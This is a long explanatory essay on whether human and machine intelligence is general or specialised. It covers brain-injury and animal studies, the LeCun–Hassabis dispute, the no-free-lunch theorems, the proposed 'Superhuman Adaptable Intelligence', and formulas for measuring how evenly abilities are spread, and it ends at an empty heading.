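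Brain activity during a task doesn't show that the task needs the active regions, so in 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues examined 80 people with brain injuries. Greater damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a greater loss of fluid intelligence, but damage to the language network did not. Loss of verbal fluency was instead predicted by damage to the language network and not by damage to the multiple-demand network.

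This is good evidence that some brain regions contribute to many kinds of reasoning and that others are more specialised. It doesn't show that the network is g, because the network could perform several functions, such as directing attention and keeping track of intermediate steps. That would fit process overlap theory at least as well as it would fit the idea of a single general ability.

### General and specialised abilities in other animals

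If general intelligence evolved, other animals may have it too. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through a maze and distinguishing smells. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their performance.

Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland found a similar pattern in 2011 when they compared 62 species of primate. One factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in measures such as tool use, innovation and learning from others. But the study compared species, so it doesn't show that a monkey that is good at one task is likely to be good at another. Studies of individual chimpanzees have produced mixed results. Esther Herrmann and Josep Call found clusters of abilities instead of a general factor in 2012, while William Hopkins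 and colleagues found a general factor among 99 chimpanzees in 2014.

In 2017 Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence and concluded it was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They warned that researchers still had to show the statistical factor reflected a real general ability. David Shuker and other critics replied that researchers can't infer how a mind works or evolved from a pattern in test scores, an objection that applies equally to human g.

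The pattern may also be weak. In a 2020 analysis, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.18 between tasks in non-human animals. If ten tests all correlated at that level, the main factor in a principal component analysis would account for 26 per cent of the variation, compared with 10 per cent if the tests were unrelated. However, short animal tests are often unreliable, which lowers the correlations.

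Some animals are specialists. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. In 1995 Deborah Olson, Alan Kamil and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three species of jay that depend less on hidden food. The nutcrackers were better at remembering locations but not colours. Evolution therefore seems to have improved their spatial memory without improving their memory in general.

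A well-known study comparing a chimpanzee with university students doesn't show that chimpanzees have a specialised memory that humans lack, because the chimpanzee had practised far more. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa briefly showed numerals on a screen, covered them with white squares, and rewarded a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, for touching the squares in numerical order. With five numerals shown for about a fifth of a second, he was right about 80 per cent of the time, while the students managed about 40 per cent. In a 2009 study by Alan Silberberg and David Kearns, two people who practised extensively matched Ayumu's accuracy.

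### Three ways to build a general mind

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes two ways a mind could handle a wide range of problems. On the compact hypothesis, a single method, not made up of narrower ones, works efficiently on every kind of real-world problem. On the ensemble hypothesis, no such method exists, and general ability comes from selecting, creating and combining many narrow problem-solvers. The post argues that the human brain is an ensemble, partly because it has separate machinery for faces and objects. But the post also notes that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests a more flexible way of learning.

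How well an ensemble works depends on whether its parts can cooperate. Stuart Armstrong, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), imagines minds with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and measures their power by multiplying the three. Minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) would have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so if all three are equally hard to build, the most specialised gives the most power. Combining it perfectly with a spatial specialist, (5, 100, 5), would produce (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. But Armstrong supposes that the parts interfere with each other and produce only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either specialist has alone.

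The numbers are invented, so they show only that generality could be a poor use of resources. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that people can specialise in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialist. Training a general mind therefore seems an effective way to get specialised skills.

Another commenter proposed a third possibility, that the mind uses a general process to acquire specialised skills. Burkart and colleagues reached a similar view of animals. They distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically, from secondary modules, which an animal builds through learning and practice.

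These accounts predict different capability profiles.

| | Compact method | Ensemble of inherited specialists | General process that builds skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | Fairly even if knowledge and experience are equal | High where a specialist exists, low elsewhere | High in practised areas, low elsewhere |
| An entirely new kind of task | Reasonable performance from the start | Poor unless an existing specialist happens to fit | Poor at first, better with practice |
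| Effect of improving at one task | Improvement on many others | Improvement only on tasks that use the same specialist | Little improvement elsewhere unless the learning process itself improves |

A real mind could combine all three, and you can't tell from an uneven profile alone whether an ability comes from an inherited specialist or from practice. Reading is a useful test because nobody inherits a specialist for it. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned adults who had learned to read as children, as adults or not at all. In the readers, including those who had learned as adults, an area of the visual cortex responded strongly to written words. A general capacity to learn can therefore produce a specialised brain response that someone could easily mistake for a sign of an inherited specialist.

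## The argument that human intelligence is specialised

The computer scientist Yann LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. While still at Meta, he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized", as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records. Many AI researchers instead think people show that general intelligence exists, and want to build a machine that has it. Their proof is that people can learn to read, play chess and do calculus, although their ancestors did none of these things.

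Yann LeCun was blunter in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a podcast episode released on 15 December 2025. He said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only appear to have it, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out the case in full.

Some who argue that human intelligence is specialised distinguish two claims that it is general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around and reasoning about space. The second is that humans can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They consider both claims circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans have it.

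### Easy for people, hard for machines

Goldfeder and colleagues say that natural selection made people good at the tasks needed to survive in the physical world. They add that an organism with traits suited to many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them.

People who argue that human intelligence is specialised cite Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at board games more easily than they could match one-year-olds at seeing and moving. How hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Crossing a cluttered room feels effortless because the brain judges distances, keeps the body balanced and corrects every step using abilities that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A pocket calculator needs only a tiny circuit to do long division, which people find hard.

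The paradox has weakened as a rule about machines. Conversation is easy for people, and computers couldn't manage it for decades, but large language models now converse fluently. The paradox seems to hold better for movement. LeCun said in February 2026 that no robot could do what a cat can, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Three of the four models in the parking-lot driving test never completed the course.

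But the paradox shows only that different tasks are hard for people and for machines. That can't show which of them is the specialist. Selection for survival doesn't have to produce a narrow mind either, since an ability to learn almost anything might help an animal survive. Rats and crows do well in many different places without being ideally suited to any of them.

### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

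Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player ever. Goldfeder and colleagues treat him as the limit of what a human can achieve by specialising in chess, and point out that the best computers play far better. They conclude that he is good only by human standards.

LeCun's explanation is that people lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead for both players means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. A computer can search a large part of such a tree, while a person has to pick a few promising lines.

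Goldfeder and colleagues also say that writing a program to beat Carlsen is not particularly difficult. That is true with modern hardware and decades of published methods, but the first program to beat a world champion was much harder to build. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky predicted a computer champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997.

The example shows that people play chess far below the best possible level, but not that their intelligence is specialised. If they fell equally far short of the best possible performance at every task, they would be weak at everything but perfectly general. LeCun's argument requires people to be close to the limit at some tasks and far from it at others. They are plausibly close to it at recognising faces and far from it at chess, but nobody knows the best possible performance at most tasks, so nobody can measure the gaps.

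### Blind spots

LeCun argues that people still feel their intelligence is general because they can imagine only the problems they can understand. If he is right, any list of tasks that people draw up will make them look more general than they are.

This is hard to test, because a failure to find a blind spot could always mean that people are unable to see it. The AI researcher Julian Togelius makes a better argument in *Copernican revolutions of the mind* (2021), based on weaknesses that people can see. His examples are searching a database, splitting large numbers into prime factors and finding the shortest path through a network. Computers do these things routinely, but people can't do them at all for most problem sizes, and he doubts that any amount of training would help.

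Togelius also explains why people rarely notice their limits. A traveller can rent a car or order coffee at almost any airport, but only because other people designed cars and coffee counters for someone of ordinary ability. He cites research by Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach, who found that people greatly overestimate how well they understand zippers, bicycles and toilets.

He also argues that each individual can do only a tiny fraction of what humanity can. He can't repair a jet engine, put a breathing tube into a patient or dance a tango. These examples are weaker evidence against human generality than the computing tasks, because he could presumably learn any one of them and lacks only the time to learn them all.

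### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no free lunch theorems, mathematical results that the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. The theorems are often summarised as showing that no learning method is best for every problem.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate one version with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds, all of them bad, and has to predict whether the other two are good or bad, which leaves four possibilities. The table shows how many predictions two learners would get right.

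| Actual taste of the last two bowls | Learner predicts bad, bad | Learner predicts bad, good |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 2 | 1 |
| Bad, good | 1 | 2 |
| Good, bad | 1 | 0 |
| Good, good | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of predictions also averages one right out of two, the same as tossing a coin. Even a learner who concludes from six bad bowls that the next two will be good does as well as the others.

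The result depends on treating all four possibilities as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the first six bowls then provide no information about the last two. If there is instead a 70 per cent chance that the last two are both bad and a 10 per cent chance of each of the other three possibilities, predicting "bad, bad" gets 1.6 right on average and predicting "good, good" gets 0.4.

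Goldfeder and colleagues cite a theorem that Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, which is about searching for good solutions rather than predicting labels. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that this theorem also averages uniformly over every function from one finite set to another. For example, if the task is to find the highest point on a map, a method that walks uphill does no better than one that checks new points at random, when results are averaged over every possible way of assigning heights to points.

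Neighbouring points on real hills usually have similar heights. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that, for a set of equally likely problems, the no-free-lunch theorem holds exactly when shuffling the heights among the points always produces another problem in the set. Shuffling a real landscape produces spikes that no real landscape resembles. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

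The usual reply to the theorems is therefore that the world has structure that a single learner can exploit in many areas. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence for this. At most one in 1,024 random strings of bits has a description that is 11 or more bits shorter than the string itself, while real data sets can be compressed a great deal. Neural networks also seem to favour simple patterns. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave higher probabilities to simpler number sequences, and so did similar untrained models with random settings.

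In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, including tables about clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks learned from these images even though the tables had no spatial structure. A design for one kind of problem can therefore work on very different kinds.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert answers the appeal to structure. He says that he never claimed all problems were equally likely, and that showing they are not doesn't tell anyone which learner to use. The learner has to suit the particular structure of the world. He gives the example of a scientist who tests several methods on held-out data and adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as one who adopts the one that did best.

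Wolpert is right that logic alone can't justify the sensible scientist's methods. Whether one learner can handle much of the actual world is an empirical question, and experiments so far suggest that it can. Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems do rule out a learner that beats every other on all conceivable problems. But they don't favour specialists in general, because a specialist's average performance across all those problems is the same as any other learner's, and it does better only on the problems that suit it.

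### Counting what a brain could compute

LeCun has another mathematical argument, based on the number of things a brain could conceivably compute. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and a visual task is a rule that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a cat, for every possible pattern of fibres.

With three fibres there are 2³, or 8, patterns. A rule assigns each pattern a yes or a no, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Ten fibres have 1,024 patterns, and the number of possible rules has 309 digits. A million fibres have about 10^301,030 patterns, and the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that number.

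LeCun is right that a brain can represent only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each stores 32 bits, it holds 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. It can therefore represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) rules, one for each state it could be in. Specifying just one rule out of all the possible ones would typically take about 10^301,030 bits, so more generous assumptions about the brain would make no practical difference.

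But the same is true of every physical system. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a computer that stored one bit in each of them would also cover almost none of the rules. The argument therefore doesn't show that people are more specialised than computers or cats. The share of rules a system can cover is also a poor measure of generality. By that measure, twenty large hard disks would be as general as a person, because they could hold the brain's 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits (400 terabytes).

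Almost all the missing rules also have no pattern, so they can't be described in much less space than a complete list of their answers would take. Being unable to learn them is a limitation, but it would rarely matter.

LeCun has also proposed a thought experiment to show that human intelligence in particular is specialised. A surgeon fits a baby with a device that scrambles the fibres of the optic nerve, always in the same way. The brain would receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would arrive in unrelated places. LeCun expects the child would never learn to see properly, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to others nearby. A neural network that connects every unit to every input would learn equally well from scrambled and unscrambled pictures.

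Nobody has tried this, but if LeCun is right, people have an inherited limit that some machines lack. The limit probably has advantages, because networks with built-in assumptions about neighbouring points usually learn to recognise ordinary pictures better than networks without them.

### Hassabis and the Turing machine

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reports, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. By "general" he meant that a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) as "approximate Turing Machines".

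A Turing machine is an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. With the right table, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could follow the same rules.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, even if this is true of brains, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Someone who carried out one instruction a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion. One core of a laptop's processor can do that many in about a second. Togelius made a similar point in 2021, and added that if a person needs rooms full of filing cabinets to keep track of the symbols, the person and the cabinets are doing the computation together.

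Another weakness of the Turing-machine argument is that a laptop with nothing useful installed is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis makes a stronger claim about brains, which is that they can learn anything computable. But a system that can follow any program may still be unable to find the right one.

His other argument is much better. He finds it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. If humans could adapt only to the kinds of task they evolved for, they should not be able to design aircraft. Chess is weaker evidence because people designed it to be playable by humans.

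A defender of LeCun could answer that no single person can build a 747, which takes thousands of specialists with computers, wind tunnels and books. But each specialist still had to learn a subject that no ancestor knew. If humans get credit for flight because they build aircraft, they should also get credit for the chess played by the programs they write. Comparisons between people and machines therefore depend on whether the people may use tools.

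### More general without being universal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that intelligence doesn't have to be either universal or merely specialised. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book about AI risk, they compare people with a falcon and a sperm whale. The falcon would drown in the sea and the whale can't fly, but people have designed machines that carry them faster than a falcon and deeper than a sperm whale. Humans are not universal, since they can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, but they are much more general than other animals or Deep Blue, a chess computer that couldn't play draughts.

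Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging generality by how much something can learn instead of how much it knows. They imagine two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere, avoid traffic at rush hour and perhaps design streets for another town. Beth's knowledge is useful for many more purposes than Alice's, and they think human learning produces more of that kind.

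They admit that they can't define this formally because they can't quantify the challenges and environments involved. They also say that no mature formal theory of generality exists. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't provide one, since nobody can calculate its result.

One mind is more general than another, however the tasks are weighted, if it can learn everything the other can, to the same standard, and many other things as well. People almost meet this condition when compared with Deep Blue, falling short only because it plays stronger chess. A current language model can solve mathematics problems that most people could never learn to solve, but may be unable to drive round a parking lot. Deciding whether the model or a person is more general requires a way of weighting the tasks, which Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing.

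### What is verbal and what is empirical

LeCun and Hassabis agree on most of the relevant facts. Both think that brains are finite, that computers play chess better than people do and that some specialisation is unavoidable. Their dispute is partly about what "general" means. If it means able to do anything computable with realistic resources, LeCun is right, but no brain or machine could ever be general in that sense. Hassabis is right if it means able to learn a very wide range of things, including many that played no part in human evolution.

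Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field. They worry that people who think of humans as general will aim only to imitate humans, and will neglect useful tasks that humans are hopeless at. This warning about research priorities is sensible, but it would apply even if "general" described people accurately.

The verbal dispute rests on an empirical question about whether breadth reduces performance. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This argument would settle the question if every task needed its own effort, but they accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. When tasks conflict, training on them together can make performance worse, an effect called negative transfer.

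Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system which also folded laundry would be as good at predicting those shapes. They also note that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, which suggests that even a broad system may work best by specialising internally.

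Game-playing programs provide evidence in the other direction. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* notes that a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo broke records in chess and also did very well at Atari video games. A general method therefore beat programs designed specially for chess. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so although the learning method was general, each network specialised in one game. This fits the view of Goldfeder and colleagues, who agree that methods which take advantage of more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge, but think training a system for one subject is still worthwhile.

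Another empirical question is whether an AI system that becomes very good at some intellectual tasks will become good at the rest. Togelius doubts that it will, and says that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, requires this. His second claim seems too strong, because a system could speed up its own development by being good at AI research alone. But his doubt is relevant to the further claim that such a system would surpass people at everything else.

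### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal of AI research with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. A system with SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure SAI by how fast a system learns new tasks. They say a good definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they reject existing definitions of AGI because each fails at least one of these tests.

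SAI is more feasible than success in every computable environment, because the system only has to be able to become good at each task when someone needs it. Taken literally, the definition is impossible to satisfy, because people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly and no system can exceed them. Requiring a system to match or exceed people would solve that problem. The range of tasks would still be huge, and nobody knows whether one system could learn all of them quickly with the resources available.

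The definition is consistent in the paper's sense because it doesn't claim to be general. This test is easy to pass. The paper says its definition is most like Chollet's, which it rejects as inconsistent mainly because he calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense". Chollet's definition would also pass if he dropped the word "general".

SAI is also in some tension with their advice to specialise. They say the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, but a system with SAI would have to be able to learn both jobs. The two ideas are compatible if a single learning system produces a separate specialist for each job, as DeepMind's method did for games. But then the learning system must be able to adapt to an enormous range of jobs, which is what many people mean by general intelligence.

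SAI does worst on assessability. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise definitions based on performance because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. Measuring learning speed also requires a list, since a system may learn card games in minutes but never learn plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify whether to measure speed in hours, examples or energy, and a company could reduce the hours by using more chips.

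Speed can also mislead if systems start with different knowledge, so researchers would have to follow Chollet's advice and compare systems with similar starting knowledge on unfamiliar tasks. To decide whether a system had SAI, they would also need to know which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined usefulness precisely and leave that to other researchers.

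## Measuring how evenly ability is spread

To decide whether a person or a language model is more general, you have to choose which tasks count and how much weight each gets. Two groups of researchers have proposed formulas that express how evenly an individual's ability is spread as a single number. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare an agent's results on easy tasks with its results on hard ones. The Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI model's results with those of people.

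### Success against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give each task a difficulty, h, and plot the share of tasks that an agent gets right at each difficulty, ψ(h). The curve usually starts high for very easy tasks and falls towards zero for very hard ones. They then calculate:

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability (Ψ) is the area under the curve. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. M is the same area, but with each success multiplied by its difficulty. If two agents have the same capability, the one with the lower M has more of its successes on easy tasks. For a given capability, M is lowest when success drops from 1 to 0 at a single difficulty. Then 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

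In this invented example, half of the tasks at each difficulty are in mathematics and half are in language. Agent P solves all the mathematics tasks up to difficulty 6 and all the language tasks up to 4. Agent Q solves all the mathematics tasks up to 8 but language tasks only up to 2.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Solves every task up to | 4 | 2 |
| Solves half of the tasks from | 4 to 6 | 2 to 8 |
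| Capability | 4 + ½ × 2 = 5 | 2 + ½ × 6 = 5 |
| M | 13 | 17 |
| Spread | √(26 − 25) = 1 | √(34 − 25) = 3 |
| Generality | 1 | 0.33 |

The agents are equally capable, but P is three times as general. In this example, the spread is half the distance between an agent's limits in the two subjects.

The formulas don't use the subject labels, though. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because with a measure that used the labels, sorting the same questions into different subjects could change which agent looked more even. The disadvantage is that specialisation and carelessness can produce the same low generality. An agent that was equally good at both subjects but careless, and got a random half of the tasks between 2 and 8 right, would score the same as Q.

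The result also depends on the mix of tasks. If three quarters of the tasks at each difficulty were in mathematics, Q's capability would rise from 5 to 6.5 and its spread would fall from 3 to 2.6, even though Q would be the same.

Spread has the same units as difficulty, so the researchers rescale generality to compare different tests. The rescaled figure runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 for an agent that does equally well at every difficulty and negative for one that does better on hard tasks. As printed, their formula takes the square root of a negative number whenever the answer should be positive, so presumably they meant to keep the sign outside the root.

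### Results for people, animals and machines

The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the correlation between generality and capability.

| Test | Who took it | Average generality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding routes through mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Continuing series of letters | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted pictures | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
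| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Video games | 23 AI systems, 1 human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |

Most of the correlations between ability and generality were positive or close to zero, so more capable individuals were not usually narrower. But about 13 per cent of the people who did the mazes had negative generality, meaning they tended to fail the easier ones.

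Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. On the letter series, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most people. They solved some hard series of that type but failed simple series of other types. On the pictures, people were the most general group. People and macaques always got more than 60 per cent of the easiest pictures right (guessing would get 50 per cent), but none of the networks did so consistently.

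The conclusion is tentative because, on another test, simple programs that learn by trial and error were more general than people of similar capability. The results are also from 2021 or earlier, so they don't cover current language models.

The table is not evidence that orangutans are more general than people. The researchers measured the difficulty of the mazes by features such as size, which didn't depend on anyone's results. They had no such measure for the orangutans' puzzles, so they used the animals' own results to set a series of pass marks for each puzzle, and treated the higher marks as harder tasks. An orangutan that reaches a high mark has automatically passed the lower ones, so its success has to fall as difficulty rises. The same applies to the video games.

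Two reasonable measures of difficulty can give different results. In one test, 419 programs sorted 150 irises into three species using the measurements of their petals and sepals. One measure called a flower difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On this measure, generality and capability correlated at −0.32, and the most capable program was a neural network. The other measure counted how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. For the same flowers and programs, the correlation was then 0.11, and the most capable program was a linear discriminant, a much simpler method.

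### Distance from the human average

Morris and colleagues use people instead of difficulty as the standard. Their jaggedness index takes three steps:

1. Subtract the human average on a task from the model's score, and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average.
2. Clip extreme values, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3.
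3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped values, z′, across all N tasks.

As a formula, the last step is:

J = √((1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²)

Here z̄′ is the average of the clipped values. A model has an index of 0 if it is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything.

The paper works through an example with two Google models and two tests. The tests are AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

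| | Mathematics (out of 15) | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, so z = 1.99 | 41%, so z = −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, so z = 2.29 | 75%, so z = 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average is 0.49, and both of its values are 1.50 away from it, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's average is 1.38 and its index is 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro does better on both tests, and its results are more even because it improved more on the puzzles, the weaker of the two.

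Two tests can only illustrate the method, since the index is then half the gap between the two scores. Morris and colleagues leave the measurement of real models to later research, which would require a much longer list of tasks. They suggest three ways to make one. The first is to list cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. This list might have ten to twenty entries, but it could miss skills that people don't have. The second is to list practical skills, which are easier to interpret, but one European catalogue contains about 14,000 of them. The third is to list what people use AI for, but those uses change as AI changes.

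The choice of tasks matters because closely related tasks can outweigh the others. If a developer tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine mathematics competitions like AIME and one set of visual puzzles, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, even though the model would be no better at the puzzles.

The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline in the example comes from competitors, whom the paper treats as experts. Ordinary adults would do much worse. If, hypothetically, they averaged 1 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 1, both models would be more than 12 standard deviations above them and would get the maximum of 3. The index would rise to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

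Clipping stops one vastly superhuman score from dominating the index, but it also hides differences among such scores. A model that was 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another would get 3 for both, and an index of 0. As models pass the ceiling on more tasks, their index could fall while their abilities become more uneven.

A related problem affects tasks that almost everyone can do. If people average 99 per cent on a test with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, a model that gets 96 per cent scores −3, the same as one that gets nothing right. Many of the failures that make AI systems seem strange are on such tasks.

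### A baseline that makes people jagged

The average person is the baseline, and so has an index of 0 on any list of tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that groups of people have their own strengths and weaknesses, but a model that shares them counts as smooth.

Using models as the baseline instead can reverse the result. The two Gemini models on their own average 13.73 in mathematics, with a standard deviation of 0.53, and 58 per cent on the visual puzzles, with a standard deviation of 17. Against this baseline, the human averages in the example are far below the models' average in mathematics and slightly above it on the puzzles.

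| | Human baseline: mathematics, puzzles | Index | Machine baseline: mathematics, puzzles | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0, 0 | 0 | −3, 0.36 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99, −1.02 | 1.50 | −1, −1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29, 0.47 | 0.91 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The models get zeros automatically, because when a baseline consists of two models and one beats the other at everything, the better one is always exactly 1 above average and the other exactly 1 below. A baseline of many models would give them a range of values, but people would still look uneven against it if they were far behind most models in mathematics and level with them on puzzles.

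The index measures how unlike people a model is, so a high value doesn't show that the model is specialised in any absolute sense. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this by calling jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". They still have a good reason to use a human baseline. People who work with an AI system tend to expect that if it can do something hard, it can also do what they find easy, and the index gives some idea of how often they will be wrong.

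Zero is too strict a standard even for this purpose, because an individual's abilities are much less evenly spread than the average of many people's. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, a person's index on those tests will be about 0.4 on average. About 7 per cent of people will have an index of at least 0.91, the figure for Gemini 3 Pro, and about 0.3 per cent will have one of at least 1.50. Comparing a model's index with the range found among individuals would therefore be more informative.

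### Rating what tasks demand

Both formulas use test scores, but a test may require abilities its name doesn't mention. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) found in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that benchmarks designed to measure one ability often make high demands on others. A model might do badly on a reasoning test because it lacks knowledge the test requires.

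They therefore rate each question on 18 scales, which run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. In one well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

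The scale for length separates the difficulty that comes from a task's length from the difficulty that comes from the ability it needs, which a single measure would combine. A model that gets simple additions right 95 per cent of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time, even though ten sums need no more mathematical ability than one.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on. This suggests that the scales are clear enough to apply consistently.

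A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it would get half the questions right. The researchers calculate it using only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. On the scale for knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62 per cent of these questions right and had an ability of 4.3. If the test repeated the 699 questions at level 5 another 500 times, the model's accuracy would drop below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Unlike the jaggedness index, the calculation doesn't use the results of people or other models.

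Ability profiles can also explain failures. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, and its surplus on the third doesn't make up for that.

The ratings predict results fairly well, which is good evidence that the scales describe something real about the questions. The ADeLe Team trained a program for each of 15 models to estimate from the ratings how likely that model was to answer a question correctly. The team reports that, given one question GPT-4o got right and one it got wrong, that model's program rated success as more likely on the right one 88 per cent of the time. For kinds of task that were not in the program's training, the figure was 85 per cent. Across all 15 models, it ranged from 73 to 85 per cent on such tasks, where guessing would give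 50.

It is weaker evidence about how evenly a model's abilities are spread. A model with an ability of 4 on every scale has evenly spread abilities only if level 4 is equally demanding on all of them, and neither the agreement between raters nor the accuracy of the predictions shows that it is. The designers also had to choose which abilities to include. The first version covers only text, so being unable to drive round a parking lot wouldn't lower a model's scores.

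### Why the choice of tasks can't be avoided

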